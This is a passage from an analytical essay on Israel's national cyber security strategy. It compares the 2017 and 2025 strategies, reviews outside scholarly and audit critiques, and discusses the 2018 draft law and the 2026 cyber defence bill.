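The Directorate replaced the 2017 brief after more than seven years. According to Tel Aviv University's *Israel National Cyber Security Strategy*, an index of the official documents, the Directorate took into account the lessons of the war that began in October 2023 and attacks by Iran and its allies on critical infrastructure and government websites.

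Shay Shabtai, a reserve colonel and consultant, compared the two strategies in a July 2025 paper for the BESA Center. He discloses that he had published a discussion paper to assist the new strategy and talked with the Directorate while it was writing, so he is not a detached reader. His paper is still critical in places, and it includes enough quotation to make the comparison useful.

Shabtai finds that the layers remain in updated form but the basic concept has changed. In 2017 Israel aimed to be a leading state in using cyberspace for growth, welfare and security. The tone was similar in 2015, when the cabinet approved the Authority and Matania told ministers that about 30 Israeli cyber firms had raised over $200 million in 2014. The vision for 2025–2028 is the narrower one of "a trustworthy, reliable and safe digital space".

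The new document has three pillars:

- Securing the national cyberspace covers safer citizens, stronger businesses and more resilient essential services.
- The "national formation" covers joint work by state agencies, readiness for digital emergencies and action against threats.
- Partnerships and future capabilities cover cooperation, research and skilled staff.

The earlier layers correspond only roughly to these pillars. Much of robustness falls under the first pillar, while resilience and national defence mostly fall under the second. The third covers research and international cooperation, which the 2017 brief treated as support for the layers.

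Matania sees organisations as the country's digital frontier, and part of that frontier has moved to their technology suppliers, which may be outside Israel. The new strategy recognises that users and owners "do not control production stages and operational aspects" of the technology they depend on, in the BESA Center paper's English wording. A company that keeps its files with a cloud provider, for example, can't inspect the provider's servers, and a flaw there can expose thousands of customers at once. To address this, the strategy includes a map of the main technology suppliers and partnerships with them.

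The strategy otherwise continues the 2015 approach. It proposes a single national system for voluntary reporting, and Shabtai notes that it generally relies on cooperation rather than enforcement. The third layer also remains vague. Action against those behind an attack appears under the heading "response to attackers", and Shabtai wants the government to decide the limits of such action, even if it does so privately.

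The strategy also includes a "cyber dome", which Gaby Portnoy, then head of the Directorate, had presented in June 2022. JNS's *Israel National Cyber Directorate Announces National 'Cyber-Dome'* (2022) describes it as using big data and artificial intelligence for "proactive defense". The name recalls Iron Dome, a comparison that had fitted Matania's framework badly, and Shabtai lists "cyber dome" among the phrases that need clarifying before anyone can use them to set priorities.

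The objective of zero significant damage to critical infrastructure is more promising, and it would be easier to fail than anything in the 2017 brief. But the Directorate's work plan, which the government published with those of its ministries in April 2025, two months after the strategy, did not include it. The plan also left out motivating businesses to improve their security and managing a national digital crisis. Shabtai notes that the plan and the strategy still largely overlap, having been finished at about the same time.

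### Priorities and activity in 2026

In July 2026 the Directorate's head of sectoral defence and critical infrastructure named attacks on supply chains, cloud services and AI systems as a priority for the next three years. Yaniv Halperin (2026), in the Israeli trade publication People and Computers, quotes him as saying that hackers have found many weak points in these systems and that the Directorate will prepare through training and exercises, among other means. The plan includes AI among the systems to defend, and it applies robustness work to the suppliers that were a concern in the new strategy.

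Yossi Karadi, the head of the Directorate, has described a more compulsory approach than the strategy's cooperative tone suggests. He told All Israel News that the planned cyber law would make security a national interest "rather than a voluntary decision by each organization". For essential organisations and digital service providers, the law would replace much of the 2015 approach of persuasion with legal duties.

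The Directorate also publishes figures on its activity, most of which concern resilience. Karadi said the Directorate handled more than 26,000 cases in 2025, about 55 percent more than the year before. Calcalist's *Israel's cyber front intensifies as attack attempts and alerts soar* reports that it sent organisations 2,304 targeted warnings, a rise of nearly 350 percent. During the June 2025 fighting with Iran, reports to its emergency centre were 75 percent above the monthly average, according to The Jerusalem Post.

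These numbers show that the CERT's successor is busy and that people call it, which was the aim of the second layer. They don't measure whether Israel is safer. A 55 percent rise in cases could mean that robustness is failing and more attacks get through, that attackers are trying harder, or that victims who once kept quiet now ask for help. To tell these explanations apart, the Directorate would need to know how many attacks organisations never report and how much damage its warnings prevented.

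The closest thing to an official statement of results is in a June 2026 audit by the State Comptroller of Israel (2026). The Directorate and the Israel Security Agency told the auditors that no cyber event had significantly harmed the economy from the start of the war until June 2025. Both agencies are responsible for preventing such an event, and their statement depends on what they count as significant harm.

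## What outside scholars and auditors have said

Outside scholars have written a good deal about Israel's cyber agencies, but few seem to have engaged with the Georgetown article. In the fullest study, *Israel and the Cyber Threat* (2023), Freilich, Cohen and Siboni review more than a dozen earlier works on Israeli cyber policy in their introduction, but do not include the article. They refer readers to a 2017 paper by Adamsky for the Directorate's strategy and to Matania's 2021 book with Rappaport for his own perspective.

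Matania gave several interviews for the book and commented on draft chapters, as did a Lior Yafe, who is probably the article's second author. The book's only table is titled "The Concept of Operations", the Directorate's name for the three-layer scheme, so the book probably treats the layers as official policy rather than as an argument by particular people. Because Matania helped with the book, it is not a wholly independent judgement of what he built.

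*The Mice that Roar* (Griffith, 2020), a Berkeley dissertation on how small countries defend themselves in cyberspace, draws on the Directorate's 2017 brief instead of the article. Griffith also gives a reason to doubt that such documents matter much. Griffith writes that Israeli strategy mostly grows out of soldiers and officials trying to solve practical problems, and that leaders avoid writing it down. A senior army officer told Griffith that a published strategy would lock the country in and soon go out of date. Griffith traces Israel's strength to older practices, such as conscription and the constant movement of people between the army and technology companies.

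The timing supports Griffith. In 2012 a Brussels think tank, the Security and Defence Agenda, ranked Israel in the top group of its index of cyber preparedness, with Finland and Sweden. The Bureau had opened only that January, and the layers did not become policy until years later. Israel had a good reputation before it adopted the framework, so that reputation is poor evidence for the framework.

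### Rival models

Matania thought the usual national security ideas were of little use in cyberspace. Matthew Cohen, Chuck Freilich and Gabi Siboni took the opposite view in *Four Big "Ds" and a Little "r"*, a 2017 article for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv. They argue that cyberthreats are not fundamentally different from other asymmetric threats, such as terrorism, in which an opponent avoids a conventional fight. Their model takes four principles from classic military strategy (detection, deterrence, defence and defeat) and adds resilience as the "little r". In the 2023 book, they note that states have no complete solution to terrorism either, but have learned to keep it at a tolerable level.

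This model is more useful to an army than to a civilian business such as a dental practice, which cannot deter or defeat attackers. It has one advantage over Matania's, because it treats detection as a separate task. The three-layer framework divides detection among a company's own monitoring, the CERT's investigations and the national situation assessment. Israel has most reason to fear attackers who hide, so there is a good case for having someone consider detection as a whole.

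Siboni had also proposed a strategy with Assaf, in INSS's *Guidelines for a National Cyber Strategy*. According to Freilich and colleagues, its main objective was to keep the state functioning even under severe attack. That gives officials a way to set priorities, which the three layers do not. They would protect a power station before a furniture shop because losing the station would disrupt more of the country. But a government that followed this rule strictly could end up protecting only the critical installations on the 2002 list and leaving out the same smaller firms.

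The best-known American scheme, "layered cyber deterrence," also has three layers. The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body set up by Congress, proposed it in 2020. The layers are to shape how other states behave, to deny attackers the benefits of an attack, and to impose costs on them. The commission sorted its measures by their effect on the adversary, while Matania sorted his by the role of the state. If a water company requires a second login code, that falls under denying benefits in the American scheme and under robustness in Matania's.

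Matania's framework is better for deciding who acts and who pays, and it works even when nobody knows who the attacker is. The American one explains more about why an attacker would stop. Under Matania's, the civilian agency can defeat the same group every month, but whether the group comes back depends on the army and the intelligence services, which the framework covers only briefly.

In September 2016, Even and colleagues raised a related problem. They asked how Israel would produce a single assessment if the Authority saw signs of an attack in civilian networks while the intelligence services held the information that would explain them, such as who was attacking and why. This is a serious difficulty for the division between attack and attacker, because each side would have only part of the evidence, and liaison officers help only if each side knows what to ask the other for.

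A month earlier, a Knesset subcommittee under Avi Dichter, a former head of the Israel Security Agency, had instead suggested that the army or the Israel Security Agency take charge of the national effort in wartime, depending on the conflict. Even and colleagues thought this unrealistic because an organisation that does not deal with civilian networks every day would struggle to take them over in an emergency. On this point they supported Matania's reasons for having one civilian team handle all the stages of an attack.

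### The 2018 draft law and Chachko's critique

The most detailed outside criticism is about legal powers. In *Persistent Aggrandizement?*, a 2020 essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, the legal scholar Elena Chachko argues that Israel's reforms have steadily enlarged the government's power at the expense of privacy and the private sector.

The heads of Israel's security agencies were the first to object to the planned law. In 2017 they wrote to the Prime Minister and the security cabinet, complaining that the Bureau's draft ignored their existing powers and the government resolutions that had left them outside the reform. They said the draft would also give the Authority broad powers without clearly defining its purpose, and could severely harm their work in cyberspace. They asked the government to scrap it and negotiate a new one.

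The Prime Minister's Office published a new draft in June 2018. How the two sides settled their dispute is not public, but the agencies did well out of it, since the draft promised to leave their powers alone. It would have allowed the Directorate to:

- require any organisation, public or private, to provide relevant information, and enter premises where it expected to find information needed to deal with an attack
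- collect security data in real time from ministries, critical infrastructure bodies and, under certain conditions, telecommunications companies
- give binding instructions to an organisation that had suffered an attack or was likely to
- work directly on an organisation's compromised network

The Directorate could step in only if a "vital interest" was at stake. Chachko calls this threshold "alarmingly low and easily manipulable". The definition covered national security, public safety, public health, the environment, the economy, organisations that provide significant services, and the prevention of substantial invasions of privacy. The Prime Minister could add any other interest. A break-in at a dating site could meet the threshold if it exposed enough customers.

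Matania and the Directorate had never given a threshold for moving from resilience to national defence. The draft law had to set one for the use of compulsory powers, but defined it so broadly that it would hardly have separated the two layers.

The draft also had safeguards. Before working on a private network, the Directorate needed the owner's consent or a judge's warrant, with a 24-hour exception for emergencies. The expected benefit had to be proportionate to the harm to the organisation's operations and to privacy. The draft limited the collection of information about identifiable people and allowed the Directorate to use what it collected only for cyber defence, not for law enforcement or general intelligence. It also provided for internal and partly independent oversight.

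These safeguards are strongest for the most intrusive power. Chachko describes no similar warrant requirement for binding instructions or continuous monitoring, and monitoring affects far more people than repairing one company's server. The emergency exception is easier to defend. An intruder can copy or delete a company's files in an afternoon, so always requiring a judge's approval first would sometimes make the power useless.

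The government's case for such powers began from the same premise as Matania's. The draft left organisations mainly responsible for their own networks, but the government argued in the explanatory notes that they could not manage alone because of the scale of the threat, the expertise needed and each organisation's narrow view of what was happening.

The notes make a strong argument for offering help, but they justify compulsion only where one firm's refusal would endanger others. Chachko accepts that compulsion may be necessary, but says outsiders know too little about past attacks to judge. The United States uses less compulsion. Its law encourages companies to share information by protecting those that do, and its civilian cyber agency cannot enter a company's network without consent.

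The draft law also included Matania's division between attack and attacker. The Directorate would deal with attacks inside Israel, and "handling the attacker" would fall to other agencies. But Section 71 let the Israel Security Agency take over the Directorate's powers when a threat involved terrorism or espionage, which would have undone the division in some of the most serious cases. A company that had opened its network to a civilian agency might then find an intelligence service using the same powers.

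Chachko also thinks the Prime Minister's control of the Directorate, which Matania had wanted, could allow political abuse, because a Prime Minister who can declare any interest vital might order the Directorate to act against content he considers disinformation. Matania's argument depends on the Prime Minister balancing competing concerns fairly, but a law also has to work when the Prime Minister doesn't do so.

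Other scholars disagree about whether the state does too much or too little. Freilich and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Siboni and Sivan-Sevilla, who found that outside critical infrastructure Israel had generally left security to the market. Their finding is compatible with Chachko's critique because it concerns everyday regulation, while Chachko mostly describes powers to use during an attack. In 2017 the cabinet merged two civilian bodies, and the army kept its own role. Cristiano (2020), in a handbook chapter on Israel, mistakenly objects that this merger joined military and civilian cybersecurity, but Cristiano's concern about people with security backgrounds running a civilian agency does not depend on that mistake.

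### Audit findings and attack figures

Even and colleagues warned in 2016 that reorganising agencies does not prove a country can defend itself better, and called for practical tests. The State Comptroller's audits are the closest public substitute for such tests. The June 2026 audit found that Israel entered the war in October 2023 with delayed legislation, little cabinet oversight and weak readiness among key economic bodies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel audit flags cyber gaps, urges national action to strengthen security*.

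Rafael Kahan reports in ynet's *Government indifference, exposed databases* (2026) that for years before the war, the cabinet held no dedicated discussions of cyber threats and the country held no national cyber drills. The President's office also sent sensitive information unencrypted, against procedure.

The encryption failure is a basic lapse in robustness, at an institution that should have been easy to reach. The missing drills matter more for the other two layers, resilience and national defence. Both need companies, ministries and security agencies to work together under pressure, and without exercises nobody can know whether they would. The three layers had been official policy since 2017, so these findings are evidence of flaws in how Israel carried out the framework, though not necessarily in the framework itself.

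Earlier audits found similar gaps. In the 2026 opinion piece *Israel is under cyberattack. Why are we still debating a defense law?*, Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler lists several of the Comptroller's findings. Organisations did not consistently follow established protection methods and rarely checked their suppliers' security. Systems with sensitive data on millions of citizens lacked the required protection.

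A November 2023 attack on Signature-IT, which hosted websites and online shops for other companies, shows why suppliers matter. The attack disrupted many sites, including the one that sold IKEA's products, the Home Center chain's website and the Nature and Parks Authority's subscription site. In several cases, the personal details of millions of customers leaked.

These failures are hard to weigh against the attacks that were stopped. Cohen and Freilich (2024), in *Israel: The Making of a Global Cyber Power*, report about 3,400 significant attacks in the early months of the Gaza war, more than double the average for that period in earlier years. They also report that Israel blocked more than 1,000 potentially disruptive attacks in early 2023. These figures are good evidence that attackers were trying harder, but like the Directorate's case counts, they do not show how many attacks succeeded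 or what damage they did.

The meaning of Matania's 95 percent also depends heavily on what counts as an "attack." Freilich and colleagues write that the Israel Electric Corporation alone typically faces hundreds of thousands of attacks a day, most of them nuisances. At 200,000 a day, the company would record 18 million in three months, over 5,000 times the number of significant attacks on the whole country early in the war.

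Goldman (2024), a strategist at US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, reviewed the 2023 book in *Lessons From Israel's Rise as a Cyber Power*. Goldman gathers from the book that Israel has suffered few significant successful attacks, and asks how it managed this without a military cyber strategy or a unified cyber command. Good civilian defence may have made up for the lack of both. But Israel's enemies may also have been less capable than it feared, or Israel may have kept some successful attacks secret. It is impossible to tell from the public record which explanation is right.

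### The 2026 defence bill

The Directorate has operated for about a decade largely under cabinet decisions and temporary regulations, according to The Jerusalem Post. One set of temporary rules requires cloud and digital service providers to report significant attacks, and lets the Directorate and the Israel Security Agency demand documents from them. Experts told CTech, an Israeli technology news site, that the rules were proportionate, but the speed and method of their approval raised concerns.

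On 22 January 2026 the government published a memorandum for a permanent National Cyber Defence Law. Ravia and Hammer (2026) note in *Israel Publishes Draft Bill on National Cyber Protection* that this was the third attempt in recent years. In June the bill passed the first of three Knesset readings with no votes against, according to The Jerusalem Post's *National Cyber Defense Bill passes first reading during war with Iran*. The Knesset rushed through other legislation in July, before the election. None of the four major laws described in The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset legislative blitz* concerned cyber defence, so the bill has probably been left for the next Knesset.

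The bill would change the robustness layer the most. According to a summary by the legal publisher Chambers, the memorandum would make every organisation responsible for a level of protection suited to its type and activity. Essential organisations would also have to meet minimum standards and keep documents to prove it, the law firm Gornitzky (2026) notes. Failure to meet the standards could bring a fine of up to 300,000 shekels, which might worry a small hosting company but is a minor expense for a bank.

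For resilience, the main change would be compulsory reporting of significant incidents. The Jerusalem Post estimates that 400 to 600 organisations would have to report, and it reports that the Directorate wanted them to do so faster than the 24 to 72 hours usual in other democracies. Fewer victims would keep quiet, at least among the largest organisations, but thousands of smaller firms would still report only if they chose to. The head of the Directorate could also order an essential organisation to fix a dangerous weakness before anyone exploits it.

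For national defence, the Directorate could give binding instructions during severe attacks that threaten national security or could spread across several sectors, according to law.co.il's summary of the draft (2026). This threshold looks narrower than the 2018 threshold of a "vital interest". Shwartz Altshuler, who supports the law, writes that it does not include access to companies' computers. If so, it drops the power that most alarmed companies in 2018.

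Some in industry have still called the proposal "draconian", and others say it addresses a problem that does not exist. Shwartz Altshuler replies that nobody would let each building's owner decide whether it needs a bomb shelter. The comparison is fair for a hosting company whose failure would harm hundreds of customers, and the audit findings make it hard to argue that persuasion alone has been enough. The comparison is less convincing for a small firm with little data and few connections to other firms, which is a reason to match the duties to the risk, as the memorandum proposes.
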